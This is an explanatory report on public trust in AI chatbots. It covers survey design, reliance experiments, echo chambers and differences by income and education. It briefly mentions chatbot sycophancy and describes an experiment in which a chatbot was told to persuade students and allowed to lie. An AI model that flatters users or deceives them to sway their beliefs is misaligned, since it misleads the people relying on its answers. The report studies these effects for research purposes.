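# Who trusts AI advice, and what that does to shared beliefs

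## Background: trust, publics and shared beliefs

People now ask AI chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok about health, law, money and politics, but they differ in how far they believe the answers. Suppose two neighbours, Ruth and Martin, each have an 80-year-old father and ask the same chatbot whether he should have a flu vaccine. It tells them both that doctors recommend the vaccine at that age and that the usual side effects are a sore arm and a day of tiredness. Ruth books an appointment, but Martin dismisses the advice because he thinks the company built the chatbot to repeat whatever drug makers and health officials want people to hear.

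Ruth and Martin got identical answers, so the difference must come from what they think of the chatbot, the company that made it and the officials whose advice it passes on. That difference matters to their two families, but if millions of people differ in the same way, and along social or political lines, it also affects which beliefs a country shares.

### Trust in a source, and use of it

Trusting a source means being willing to accept its statements as true without checking each one. This trust can be narrow, as when someone trusts a chatbot only for recipes. People can also place trust well or badly. Trust is calibrated when it rises and falls with the source's accuracy.

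Nobody can do without trust. In *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles*, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen uses his own belief in climate change as an example. He has not gathered the evidence himself. He trusts science journalists, who trust the institutions that certify scientists. Even the climatologist who analyses an ice core relies on statisticians and on whoever programmed the software. So Ruth is not gullible merely because she didn't read the clinical trials, since asking her doctor would also have required trust.

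Use is separate from trust, since Martin used the chatbot as much as Ruth did. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reports that the company had 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026. Pew Research Center's *About a quarter of U.S. adults use chatbots daily* (2026) reports that 24% of U.S. adults used chatbots every day in February 2026, 25% used them less often and 51% did not use them.

Much of this use is asking for advice. *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* (Rijo, 2026) reports OpenAI's own data, in which practical advice is the largest category, at 28.1% of requests. News is a less common use. *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots* (Haner, 2026) reports that 15% of American adults got news from chatbots at least sometimes in August 2026, up from 9% a year earlier, and that only 1% preferred to get it that way. Of those who ever did,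 57% said they came across inaccurate information at least sometimes. So more than half of these people keep using a source they believe has given them wrong information. They may check what they read, or ask only when a mistake would matter little. Usage figures don't show whether they do either, and can't be treated as a measure of trust.

### Trust in people and trust in institutions

Social scientists had been measuring trust for decades before chatbots arrived, and much of the work on AI borrows their terms. The political scientist Eric Uslaner, in *Trust Across the Globe and Time*, defines generalized trust as trust in strangers, especially those who are different from oneself. Particularized trust is trust in people like oneself, and may come from experience or from stereotypes. Uslaner distinguishes both from strategic trust, which people build up from daily dealings with others,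 as when Ruth trusts her plumber because the last three repairs held.

That last distinction is hard to make in practice, since most people deal most closely with people like themselves. Newton and Zmerli (2011), in *Three forms of trust and their association*, therefore use a broader definition, under which particularized trust is trust in specific people or groups, whether one knows them personally or sees them as similar to oneself. This definition is more useful for surveys, and it covers Martin's trust in both his brother-in-law and fellow members of his church.

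The standard survey question on generalized trust has respondents choose between "most people can be trusted" and "you can't be too careful in dealing with people". In the General Social Survey, a long-running American poll, the share who chose the first answer fell from 46% in 1972 to 34% in 2018. Silver, Keeter and colleagues (2025), in *Americans' Trust in One Another*, found the same 34% in a poll conducted in 2023 and 2024.

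The question is crude because it allows no middle answer and leaves each respondent to decide how far "most people" reaches beyond family and acquaintances, a distance that researchers call the radius of trust. Newton and Zmerli preferred a set of items from the World Values Survey. Between 2005 and 2007, 29,163 people in 22 democracies rated their trust in six groups on a four-point scale: family, neighbourhood, people they knew personally, people they were meeting for the first time, people of another religion and people of another nationality. The answers fell into two clusters, roughly the familiar and the unfamiliar, with neighbours and acquaintances partly in both. Average trust was 3.3 for the familiar groups and 2.3 for the unfamiliar ones.

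Of the people with high generalized trust (trust in strangers), 99% also had high particularized trust (trust in their own circle), but only 45% of those with high particularized trust had high generalized trust. Trusting strangers therefore seems to require trusting one's own circle.

Researchers disagree about how fixed generalized trust is. Uslaner holds that people learn it early in life from their parents and that later experience hardly changes it. Silver and colleagues asked more than 4,000 Americans the standard question in 2020 and again in 2025. In that time, 14% became trusting and 11% stopped being trusting. People who did not live comfortably were more likely to lose trust. Some of this change is probably noise, because the question allows only two answers and people near the middle have to choose one. Still, a quarter of people changing their answer in five years is more than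 Uslaner's view would suggest.

Institutional trust is confidence in bodies such as government, the press, science or companies. The World Values Survey measures part of it by asking how much confidence people have in parliament, the government, political parties, the justice system, the civil service and the police, from a great deal to none at all. Institutional trust is loosely associated with trust in other people. Silver and colleagues found that 22% of Americans who trust most people also trust the federal government most of the time, compared with 11% of other Americans. They note that researchers disagree about which kind of trust leads to the other.

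A chatbot does not fit neatly into this scheme. It talks like an acquaintance, but it is nobody's neighbour and a company owns it. Martin objected to the institutions involved, the company and the health officials, and many people share his distrust. The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (2026) cites a Pew survey of 5,119 adults in which 67% distrusted the government to regulate AI and 59% distrusted companies. Someone with those doubts may still find the chatbot's answers useful and right.

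### What a society holds in common

Shared epistemics are the facts, trusted sources and ways of settling disputes that a society has in common ("epistemic" means related to knowledge). They matter because societies make many decisions through public debate, and *A Full Epistemic Stack*, an essay on how societies produce and spread knowledge, argues that such debate depends on broadly shared access to a body of knowledge.

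Common facts, such as that flu is more dangerous at eighty than at thirty, are the easiest of the three to see. Common sources are people and organizations that most of the public believes, such as a family doctor or the evening news. Common sources have declined in the United States. Silver and colleagues point to falling newspaper circulation and shrinking audiences for local television news, and conclude that fewer Americans share a media diet than a few decades ago. Common ways of settling disputes include clinical trials, court verdicts, vote recounts and published corrections. People who distrust each other can still use these, as long as both sides accept the result.

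The three can fail separately, and it matters which one fails. If Ruth and Martin disagree about the vaccine but would both accept the result of a large trial, such a trial could settle their disagreement. Suppose instead that Martin gets his father vaccinated because a podcast host he likes came out in favour. A pollster would now record that the neighbours agree, but their agreement will last only as long as the host's opinion does. Counting the facts people agree on at one moment can therefore make a society look more united than it is.

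Epistemic fragmentation is the loss of this common ground, in which groups come to differ in the facts they accept and the sources they trust. Ordinary disagreement does not amount to it. The experts quoted in *The Verification Crisis* (2026), a study of AI-made disinformation, use the phrase differently, to describe their fear that people will give up on knowing anything. A society could fall into that despair without any division between groups, and hostile groups can each be sure of their facts.

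Shared beliefs can be false. If everybody took their facts from one chatbot, the public would have common facts, but it would also share the chatbot's mistakes, and fewer people would be in a position to notice them. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026), which sets out a framework for AI systems that people rely on for knowledge, accordingly treats making the systems trustworthy as only one part of the task. Another part is strengthening the social and technical infrastructure around them.

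### Bubbles and echo chambers

Groups can lose their common ground in two different ways, and Nguyen's paper is the standard account of the difference. In an epistemic bubble, people do not hear other relevant voices, which can happen without anyone intending it. Nguyen describes getting his news from Facebook friends whom he chose because he liked them, and people tend to like those who resemble them. He imagines a circle made up entirely of excellent professors of aesthetics. He would learn all about opera and ballet in New York from them, but might miss his own country's slide into fascism. Every member of that circle is reliable, but together they don't cover everything he needs to know.

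A bubble also inflates its members' confidence, because they keep meeting agreement and count it as fresh evidence. Nguyen borrows Wittgenstein's example of a reader who goes through a stack of identical newspapers and grows surer of the headline with each copy. Similarly, if three friends ask the same chatbot a question and compare its answers, any agreement adds little evidence because the answers come from one source.

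People in an echo chamber hear outside voices but have learned to distrust them. Nguyen defines an echo chamber as a community whose members trust one another far more than they trust outsiders. Members create this gap by discrediting outsiders and building up one another's credentials. Membership also requires agreement on some core beliefs, including those that justify the gap. His main example comes from Kathleen Hall Jamieson and Joseph Cappella's study of the American radio host Rush Limbaugh, who attacked the "mainstream media" so consistently that his listeners had a reason to dismiss contrary reports before hearing them.

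More information corrects a bubble, because its members lack facts and have no particular reason to reject them. It does little for an echo chamber and can make matters worse. Nguyen takes the mechanism from the philosopher Endre Begby, who calls it evidential pre-emption. Suppose a friend has warned Martin that any chatbot will push vaccines. When a chatbot recommends one, the friend's prediction comes true, which gives Martin a reason to trust the friend more. A better-argued answer would have the same effect. Something like this happened with Pizzagate, the conspiracy theory that a pizza restaurant housed a child sex trafficking ring. A believer named Edgar Welch went there with a rifle, found no captive children and surrendered to police. Users of the online forum where the theory had grown decided that he was a paid actor.

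Members of an echo chamber can be intelligent and diligent. Nguyen imagines a teenager raised in one who eagerly seeks out new sources and tests each against what she already believes. Because her starting beliefs about whom to trust are wrong, her diligence takes her further astray. Distrusting nearly everyone can even be correct, and Nguyen's example is an anti-Nazi in Germany during the rise of the Nazi party. The problem in an echo chamber is that members' distrust of outsiders doesn't depend on how reliable those outsiders are.

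Nguyen argues that the way out depends on trust. Derek Black, the son of a neo-Nazi and a young star of white nationalist radio, left the movement after a Jewish fellow student, Matthew Stevenson, kept inviting him to Shabbat dinners and slowly won his trust. Black began to rebuild his beliefs only after that. Nguyen admits that nobody knows how to bring this about reliably.

Nguyen's distinction between bubbles and echo chambers is clearer than the evidence for it. The idea of an echo chamber rests on Jamieson and Cappella's study of one corner of conservative media and some striking individual stories. Other researchers have used both terms loosely, and *Modeling the Movement of Beliefs* (2025) notes that this sometimes makes their findings impossible to compare. Several studies have found that liberals and conservatives visit much the same news sites, and some of the researchers concluded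 that worries about bubbles and echo chambers are overblown. Nguyen correctly replies that such data count only against bubbles, because people can read a source every day and believe none of it. But this doesn't show that echo chambers are common, because the data don't test for them. Experiments in which sceptics talk to a chatbot can test his claim that contrary information doesn't change the minds of people in echo chambers.

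### From one answer to a society's beliefs

How Ruth's trust and Martin's distrust affect their country's beliefs depends partly on who else is like them. If trust in chatbots were scattered at random, each group would have a similar mix of people who trust them and people who don't, and the groups' average beliefs would shift together. If trust follows income, education or party, the same chatbot answer will move some groups more than others.

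Ruth and Martin got identical replies, but different chatbots might give conflicting answers, and a single chatbot may slant its reply towards what the user seems to want to hear, a tendency known as sycophancy. What people tell a survey about their trust is also an uncertain guide to how far their beliefs move and what they do with advice. Ruth may say that she trusts the chatbot without changing her mind about anything, while Martin may scoff at its advice but still ring the clinic a week later.

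The effect on the gap between them depends on where they started. If Ruth already favoured the vaccine, the reply could hardly move her, so any movement by Martin towards her view narrows the gap. If both began as doubters, a gap opens because Ruth trusts the reply more and moves further. The same unequal trust can therefore bring a public's beliefs closer together on one question and push them further apart on another.

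Researchers have measured these steps mostly in the United States and Britain, and trust differs widely elsewhere. Newton and Zmerli report that only eight of the 93 countries in the World Values Survey of 2000 had a majority who said that most people can be trusted. Five of the eight were rich nations in north-western Europe.

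## What surveys measure when they ask about trust in AI

In an American survey in October 2025, 12% of adults said they trusted political information from AI chatbots most of the time or more (Shin, 2026, *Where Americans Get and Trust Political Information*). In a UK survey that December, 63% said they trusted chatbots at least "somewhat" for information about elections (Enock and Margetts, 2026, *Large Language Models in the UK*). Most of this fivefold gap probably comes from differences in how the researchers asked and whom they asked.

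### Why the two figures are so far apart

The biggest reason is that the researchers drew the line between trusting and not trusting in different places. Shin asked how much of the time people trusted each source, and counted only those who answered "most of the time" or "just about always". Enock and Margetts offered four answers from "not at all" to "very much" and counted the top two, so mild trust was enough. The UK figure would fall sharply with a stricter cutoff, since only 15.6% trusted chatbots "very much" on elections. A looser cutoff would raise the American figure, but not to 63%, because more than half of Americans said they "almost never" trusted chatbots for political information.

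The questions also cover slightly different topics. "Political information" includes argument and opinion, while "information about elections" could mean how to register or when the polls close, where people have less reason to suspect bias. In the UK survey, trust varied by topic from 71% for public services to 38% for personal relationships.

The results also depend on who was sampled. Shin describes the 2,954 Americans as nationally representative. Enock and Margetts recruited through Prolific, a website where people sign up to take paid studies, and matched their sample to the UK population by age, gender and region. Pollsters call this an opt-in sample. For a probability panel, they pick people at random, for instance from a list of addresses, and so reach some who would never have signed up. Matching by age and region doesn't fix this, because 70-year-olds who take online surveys for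 money aren't typical of their age group. In the UK survey, 92.7% of people had used a chatbot, compared with 58% in an Ipsos survey for the BBC.

Comparing trust in chatbots with trust in other sources is often more informative than the figure for chatbots alone, because each survey uses the same answer scale for every source. In the American survey, chatbots came last of three, behind traditional media (37%) and social media (20%). In the UK survey, they came ahead of newspapers, television and social media. Different answer scales can't explain that reversal. It could reflect a real difference between the countries, or Prolific users could have unusually low trust in newspapers. Finding out would require giving the same questionnaire to the same kind of sample in both countries.

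Some polls about "trust in AI" include questions about companies, government regulation or AI's effects on society rather than chatbots' answers. ABC News' *Americans are increasingly using AI bots* (2026) reports a CNN poll in which 69% of Americans trusted AI companies "a little" or "not at all" to do what is best for their users. It also reports Pew's finding that between 2024 and 2026, the share of Democrats who doubted that the government would regulate AI effectively rose from 54% to 74%, while the share of Republicans fell from 70% to 61%. This is probably because a Republican president replaced a Democratic one in the meantime, so the question measures trust in the government of the day at least as much as views about AI. Pew also found that 40% expected AI in general to harm society over the next 20 years, while 16% expected it to do good.

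### The UK survey in detail

Enock and Margetts surveyed 2,002 adults aged 19 to 93, of whom 59% had a university degree and 89% rated their own digital skills as good or very good. The questionnaire described AI chatbots, gave examples such as ChatGPT and Gemini, and excluded voice assistants like Siri and Alexa. People then rated how far they trusted six sources: chatbots, experts on the topic, friends and family, Google or another search engine, newspapers and television, and social media. Each person answered for two of six topics, chosen at random, so about 650 people answered on each topic.

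The table gives the results for chatbots. Its last two columns come from regressions, which estimate how much one characteristic matters when the others are held constant. The characteristics were weekly chatbot use, age, gender, having a degree, and political position on a scale from 0 (extremely left) to 100 (extremely right).

| Topic | Trust chatbots at least somewhat | Trust them very much | Odds ratio for weekly use | Odds ratio for 10 points further right |
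|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public services | 70.8% | 23.5% | 3.39 | 1.08 |
| Climate change | 69.8% | 24.4% | 4.17 | 1.02 |
| Legal matters | 69.0% | 18.7% | 4.54 | 1.12 |
| Health | 66.9% | 18.0% | 3.64 | 1.06 |
| Elections | 63.0% | 15.6% | 3.27 | 1.12 |
| Personal relationships | 37.6% | 9.7% | 3.52 | 1.11 |

On most topics, people trusted experts, search engines, and friends and family more than chatbots, but on climate change they trusted chatbots more than friends and family. Search engines now put AI-written summaries above their results, so some of the people who said they trusted Google more than a chatbot may have been thinking of text written by a similar AI model.

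Weekly use was by far the strongest predictor of trust, with an odds ratio of 3.27. The odds of trusting are the number of people who trust divided by the number who don't, so 63% corresponds to odds of 63 to 37, or 1.7. Weekly users had 3.27 times the odds of other people. Overall, 63% of the sample trusted chatbots on elections, and about 68% used chatbots weekly. Ignoring the other characteristics, these figures imply that roughly 72% of weekly users and 44% of everyone else trusted chatbots on elections, which makes weekly users about 1.6 times as likely to trust them. Enock and Margetts overstate the difference when they write that regular users were 3.27 times "more likely" to trust chatbots.

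The same arithmetic shows roughly how much the sample matters. Only 35% of people in the Ipsos survey used chatbots weekly. With that share, trust on elections in the UK survey would have been about 54%. This estimate is rough and assumes that weekly users on Prolific resemble weekly users elsewhere, but nine points is a large difference to come from the recruitment method.

Political leaning had small effects, and only the odds ratios of 1.11 and 1.12 are large enough to rule out chance with any confidence. These ratios are for each ten points on the scale, so they compound over larger differences. Somebody at 75 has about 1.8 times the odds of somebody at 25, which would raise trust from 56% to 69%. That gap is noticeable, but less than half as big as the one between weekly users and other people.

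Age had a similar-sized effect, with each extra decade raising the odds of trusting chatbots by 12% to 14% on elections, legal matters and health. Polls that don't control for how much people use chatbots can show the opposite, as Shin did in the United States, where younger people use them more. Men were more likely than women to trust chatbots only on public services, and having a degree made no reliable difference on any topic.

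### Does use breed trust, or trust breed use?

The link between use and trust has several possible explanations. Ruth may trust chatbots because she has asked them hundreds of questions and the answers worked out. She may have started using them because she already believed they were good. Or she may enjoy new technology, and so both use chatbots and think well of them. Use can also grow without trust growing. Enock and Margetts point out that people may choose a source that is always available and trusted enough over a better one that is hard to reach.

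A single survey can't separate these explanations. Interviewing the same people repeatedly would show whether trust rises before or after they start using chatbots, but something else, such as a new job, could still change both trust and use. An experiment would be more convincing. Researchers could give a random half of a group of non-users free access to a chatbot, then ask everyone the trust question six months later. To test whether trust affects use, they could show a random half of a group evidence of how accurate chatbots are, then count how often each half used one.

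In a laboratory study, *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had students discuss five reasoning questions in a row with a chatbot. When nobody told the students whether the chatbot had been right, their willingness to adopt its answers started high and did not systematically change from one conversation to the next. This counts against the idea that exposure alone builds trust quickly, though five short conversations are a poor stand-in for a year of daily use.

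### Stated trust and reliance

Stated trust is how much trust people report in a survey, and reliance is how much advice changes what they think or do. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), a study of health advice from chatbots, uses a standard definition of trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour. It cites an experiment in which a task's difficulty and uncertainty changed how much people relied on an AI system but not how much they trusted it.

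Researchers measure reliance by having people make an estimate, showing them advice and letting them revise. The usual measure is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Suppose Ruth guesses that 40% of people over 80 had a flu vaccine last winter. A chatbot tells her 80%, and she settles on 50%. She has moved 10 points out of a possible 40, so her weight of advice is 0.25. A weight of 0 would mean that she ignored the chatbot, and a weight of 1 would mean that she adopted its figure.

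The measure becomes unreliable when the advice is close to the first estimate. If the chatbot had said 42% and Ruth had ended on 46%, her weight would be 3. If it had said 40%, the same as her first estimate, the formula would divide by zero. Researchers drop such cases or cap the results, and these choices can change the findings.

The method used to calculate how much weight people give advice can change which source appears most influential. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (Liu and Sinchaisri, 2026), 69 people made forecasts for an imaginary city, then saw advice described as coming from a personal AI assistant, a company's AI system or a human expert. Averaged person by person, the weights were about 0.41 for the personal assistant, 0.38 for the company's system and 0.44 for the human, and the differences could easily be chance. A method that counts cases more heavily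 when the advice was far from the first estimate gave 0.55, 0.65 and 0.55 from the same data, which moved the company's AI from last place to first.

In another part of the experiment, people had to type a code within ten seconds to see the assistant's advice. They saw it 51% of the time with a four-character code and 30% of the time with a ten-character code. Reliance also depends on how often people seek advice, and weight of advice leaves out those who never look at it.

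For questions with two possible answers, researchers count how often people switch to the advised answer. In *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025) asked 410 Americans 40 questions about which of two countries had the larger or smaller population. People then saw an answer they believed was ChatGPT's but that came from an earlier participant. When the two answers conflicted, people switched 58% of the time. Switching gained them almost nothing, since the advice was right about as often as they were (62.5% against 62.7%).

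After the task, Colombatto and colleagues asked people how far they trusted ChatGPT. Trust in its advice on this task had a correlation of 0.58 with how often people had switched, and trust in its advice in general had a correlation of 0.41. General trust therefore accounted for about 17% of the variation in behaviour, and even this may be an overestimate, because people had just watched themselves take or refuse the advice. People who thought ChatGPT might be conscious said they trusted it more in general, but they took its advice slightly less.

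Other experiments found a wider gap between trust ratings and behavior. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, entered people in a lottery for £97 and asked how much of the prize they would give to a malaria charity. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT, some with another participant and some with nobody. People rated ChatGPT as far more trustworthy than the human advisers. But they pledged an average of £25.80 after talking to ChatGPT, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 with no advice, and these differences were small enough to be due to chance.

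The similarity of the advice explains at least part of this. When the advisers suggested an amount, ChatGPT's average was £36.70 and the humans' was £35.90, so people who followed either would have chosen about the same amount. The study was also too small to exclude a difference of a few pounds. Still, it shows that a large lead in trust ratings need not come with any difference in what people do with their money.

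People can also rely on AI that they say they distrust. In *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), students told interviewers that they distrusted AI because it makes things up and is weak at mathematics, but they relied on it heavily anyway. They trusted human experts more but consulted them less. A poll about trust would have counted these students as sceptics. The paper's explanation is that trust is driven by judgements of competence, while reliance depends more on how comfortable it is to ask.

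### Calibrated trust

Whether it is good to rely on advice depends on how accurate the adviser is. Suppose that Ruth's errors and the chatbot's are independent and that neither consistently guesses too high or too low. Her best final answer is then an average that gives more weight to the more precise estimate. If *r* is the chatbot's precision divided by hers, the best weight of advice is *r* ÷ (1 + *r*). When both are equally precise, *r* is 1 and she should move halfway toward the chatbot's estimate.

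Liu and Sinchaisri use the same formula in reverse to infer from people's behaviour how precise they think an adviser is. Ruth's weight of 0.25 implies an *r* of one third, so she acted as if the chatbot were a third as precise as her own guess. If it was three times as precise as her guess, she should have moved to 70%.

If Ruth's trust were calibrated, she would give more weight to advice from accurate chatbots and less to advice from inaccurate ones. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) defines two ways to fail at this, overreliance (accepting wrong AI answers) and underreliance (rejecting correct ones). Martin was underrelying when he dismissed sound advice about the flu vaccine. According to *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making*, people need to judge their own accuracy as well as the adviser's to use advice well, and they often give good advice too little weight.

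Jones and colleagues tested whether people calibrate their reliance on a chatbot as they get to know it. In their third experiment, one version of the chatbot argued for the right answer in each of the first four conversations, and another argued for the wrong answer every time. In the fifth conversation, both argued against an answer that the student had got right and felt very sure of. Among students who saw the correct answer after every conversation, 67% gave way to the chatbot with the good record and 21% to the one with the bad record. Among students who never saw the correct answers, the figures were 38% and 48%, a difference that could be chance.

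People calibrated their trust only when somebody told them the truth each time. Calibration also had a downside, because the students who had learned that their chatbot was reliable were the easiest to talk out of a correct answer.

In the second experiment, which also gave no feedback, students rated how often a chatbot was wrong on a seven-point scale. The chatbot that was always right scored 3.0, and the one that was always wrong scored 4.0. On the last question, the accurate chatbot persuaded students 90% of the time and the inaccurate one 89% of the time. A survey would have picked up the difference in perceived accuracy, but that difference didn't affect the students' choices.

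The researchers told the chatbot to be as persuasive as possible and allowed it to lie. Makers of ordinary chatbots don't do this, so the students probably gave way more often than people do in everyday use. The need for feedback is harder to dismiss, because people get so little of it in everyday use. They mostly ask chatbots about things they don't know. Bad advice about a pension may take decades to show, and many political questions never get a final answer.

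Without feedback, people judge an answer by how it looks. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) cites evidence that citations can raise trust in an answer even when they barely support it. In a shopping-research experiment described in *The Decision to Verify*, people using an AI search tool tended to accept its first answer, even on hard tasks where it was often wrong.

A poll in which 63% of people trust chatbots could be good or bad news, depending on how often chatbots are wrong about elections and whether the people who trust them ask the questions that chatbots get right.

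### Checks for reading a poll

Anyone who comes across a new figure for trust in AI can learn a lot from a few minutes with the questionnaire:

- Read the exact question. It may be about chatbots' answers, AI in general, the companies or the government.
- See which answers count as trust. If "somewhat" is among them, look for the share who chose the strongest answer as well.
- Compare chatbots with other sources in the same poll before comparing them with chatbots in another poll.
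- Find out how the pollster recruited people and what share of them use chatbots. If the share is far above the national figure, trust is probably too high as well.
- Check whether differences between groups survive once use is held constant.
- Don't infer behaviour from the figure. For that, look for an experiment in which people could change their minds or spend real money.

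## How trust in AI differs by income and education

Better-off Americans use chatbots more than poorer Americans, and more of them expect AI to do good. But among people who get health information from chatbots, poorer users are about as likely as richer ones to call it highly accurate. Whether richer people appear to trust AI more therefore depends on whether a poll measures use, trust in the answers or optimism.

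### Use, trust and optimism by income

*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports the February 2026 Pew survey that supplied several of the figures given earlier. Pew questioned 5,119 adults from its American Trends Panel, a probability panel, with a margin of error of 1.6 percentage points for the whole sample. Of the panel members Pew invited, 87% took part, but the response rate is 3% after counting people who declined to join the panel or later left it. Pew partly corrects for this by weighting the answers to match the population on age, education, race, party and volunteering.

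Pew sorts people into three income groups after adjusting for household size and local prices. Middle income is two-thirds to double the panel's median, or about $51,900 to $155,600 a year for a household of three. The lower-income group therefore includes many working families as well as people in poverty.

Two other surveys of the same panel cover health. Pew Research Center's *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* reports a June 2026 survey of 3,488 adults. It defines chatbot health users as people who ever use a chatbot for at least one of eight purposes, such as working out what is causing a symptom or understanding lab results. For *Where Do Americans Get Health Information, and What Do They Trust?*, Pasquini, Stocking and colleagues (2026) surveyed 5,111 adults in October 2025 and asked those who got health information from chatbots, even rarely, how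 accurate it was.

| Question | What it measures | Lower income | Middle income | Upper income | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ever uses a chatbot | Use | 41% | 49% | 66% | Gottfried and colleagues |
| Uses a chatbot for health | Use | 28% | 33% | 48% | Pew Research Center |
| Calls chatbots' health information extremely or very accurate (users only) | Trust in the answer | 20% | 16% | 19% | Pasquini and colleagues |
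| Expects AI to be good for society over 20 years | Optimism | 14% | 16% | 23% | Gottfried and colleagues |
| Expects AI to be good for them personally | Optimism | 17% | 22% | 34% | Gottfried and colleagues |

AI use and optimism about AI both rise steeply with income, though optimists are a minority in every group. Even among upper-income Americans, more expected AI to harm society (33%) than to benefit it (23%). The income groups differ most in how they expect AI to affect them personally. Among upper-income people, 34% expected to benefit and 24% expected to be harmed, compared with 17% and 32% of lower-income people. Part of the gap in optimism comes from uncertainty, since 27% of lower-income people weren't sure how AI would affect them, compared with 11% of upper-income people.

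Trust in the answers hardly varies with income. The figures of 20%, 16% and 19% are each uncertain by several points, because only the roughly four in ten adults who got health information from chatbots could rate it. There could be a small difference between income groups, but not one close to the 25-point gap in overall use.

The mismatch between use and optimism is even sharper by age. Adults under 30 are the age group most likely to use chatbots (66%) and the most likely to expect AI to harm society (48%).

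### Education

The tables in *Americans and AI 2026* break the results down by income but not by education, so the education figures come from the two health surveys. The June 2026 figures measure use rather than trust: 44% of college graduates used chatbots for health, compared with 34% of people with some college education and 23% of people with a high school education or less.

Among people who got health information from chatbots, those with some college education were the most likely to call it highly accurate, at 23%, followed by college graduates at 19%. The share was 14% both for people with a high school education or less and for those with postgraduate degrees. The nine-point gap between people with some college and these last two groups is probably too big to be chance.

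The most and least educated users may be sceptical for different reasons. In the same survey, 57% of postgraduates found chatbots' health information very easy to understand, compared with 30% of people with a high school education or less. A nurse with a master's degree might understand an answer and notice what it leaves out, while someone who struggles with the wording might not feel sure enough to call it accurate. This explanation is a guess, but if it is roughly right, a regression that fits a straight line across education levels could find no effect. The UK survey by Enock and Margetts, which compared people with and without degrees, found no reliable difference in trust.

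The gap in health use may also be smaller than Pew's figures suggest. KFF (2026), an American health policy research organization, polled 2,480 adults in May 2026 and found that about three in ten in every income and education group used AI for health information at least monthly. Pew asked whether people *ever* used chatbots for any of eight purposes. Both results can be right if better-off people are more likely to have tried a chatbot for health but not much more likely to use one regularly. The lists of purposes may also have helped some respondents more than others to remember using AI.

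The three main explanations for these patterns lead to different predictions. If exposure builds trust, people whose jobs involve AI, who tend to be better off, should trust it most. If knowing more about AI makes it less appealing, people who know little about it should be the keenest. If access matters most, poorer people should turn to chatbots because they can't afford a doctor or lawyer, whatever they think of the answers.

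### Exposure

Better-off Americans come across chatbots more. Gottfried and colleagues found that 59% of upper-income adults had heard a lot about them, compared with 36% of lower-income adults, and that one in five lower-income adults had heard nothing at all. Work is one of the main places people use them, since 38% of employed adults used chatbots for job tasks.

People with more exposure also think better of AI. Among adults who had heard a lot about it, 29% expected to benefit personally, compared with 17% of those who had heard a little. Pasquini and colleagues found that 45% of people who often got health information from chatbots called it highly accurate, while 13% of occasional users did. KFF (2026) polled 1,343 adults in February and March 2026 and found that 69% of those who had used AI for physical health advice in the past year trusted it a great deal or a fair amount on health,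 compared with 18% of those who had not. These American results are similar to the UK finding that weekly use is the strongest predictor of trust, and they also don't show whether use or trust came first.

Some evidence suggests that distrust of AI often comes before non-use. About half of American adults don't use chatbots. Most of them told Pew that lack of interest was a major reason, and privacy and accuracy were the next most common concerns. In the June survey, 21% of people who felt more concerned than excited about AI used chatbots for health, compared with 60% of those who felt more excited.

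The similar levels of trust across income groups are also evidence that exposure doesn't fully explain trust. Upper-income people use chatbots much more, so if use steadily built trust, those who ask about health should rate the answers more highly than lower-income users do. The youngest adults also don't fit the idea that exposure makes people hopeful about AI in general.

What people learn from using AI probably depends on whether they can check its answers. An accountant who asks a chatbot about tax rules will catch some of its mistakes and may learn when to believe it. Someone who asks about a rash at home usually won't find out whether the answer was right. In Jones and colleagues' experiments, students adjusted their reliance on a chatbot only when somebody told them the right answers, which suggests that feedback matters. Using AI at work could therefore raise or lower trust, depending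 on how well the chatbot does the job.

### Knowledge

The seven studies in *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (Tully, Longoni and Appel, 2025) mostly found that people who understand AI less want to use it more. Most people the researchers surveyed expected the opposite, with majorities of 64% to 74% in each of four groups, including business students and LinkedIn users. The researchers also asked 36 executives at a European insurance company which customers they would target for AI products, and all 36 chose the more knowledgeable ones.

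Researchers measured "AI literacy" by testing what people knew, for example with a 25-question quiz on how AI and algorithms work, and "receptivity" by asking how willing people were to use AI. In one study, 234 American undergraduates took the quiz, saw a sample of ChatGPT's writing and rated how much they would use such a tool for four written assignments, from 1 (not using it) to 5 (handing in its work unchanged). Students with lower quiz scores were more willing to use the tool, but the effect was modest. Ten more correct answers went with a rating about half a point lower.

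Tully and colleagues think people who know little about AI are more drawn to it because it seems magical to them. When a chatbot judges whether a joke is funny, they may conclude that it has a sense of humour, and feel awe. Someone who knows that it matches patterns in text is less impressed. In a sample of 1,006 people chosen to resemble the US population, those who scored lower on knowledge of AI more often saw it as magical, and this accounted statistically for part of their greater preference for AI over a human.

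If awe is the reason, the effect should disappear for tasks that don't seem to need human qualities, such as calculation. The final study tested this by showing one group tasks that seem distinctively human and another group tasks that don't. People who knew less were keener on AI than people who knew more for the human-seeming tasks, but less keen for the others. This is good support for the explanation, because if less informed people tended to say yes to everything, they would have been keener in both groups.

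People can be receptive to AI without trusting it. In a study of 1,000 people, those with lower scores were more interested in using AI, even though they thought it less capable and feared its effects on humanity more. Polls on use, trust and optimism would therefore give different pictures of such a person.

The evidence is also weaker for chatbots than for AI in general. One of the seven studies asked 401 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, how often they had used five kinds of AI tool in the past six months. Tully and colleagues averaged the five answers. *AI Receptivity or AI Adoption Breadth?* (Inouzhe Valdes, 2026) analysed them separately, controlling for age, income, gender, general knowledge and desire for autonomy. The link was strong for image generators, productivity tools, website designers and health apps. The estimated chance of never having used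 such a tool rose from 50% for people with very low scores to 82% for people with very high ones. For writing assistants such as ChatGPT, it rose only from 27% to 35%, which could be due to chance. A weaker link did appear for writing assistants with Tully and colleagues' original controls, which included readiness to adopt new technology but not age or income.

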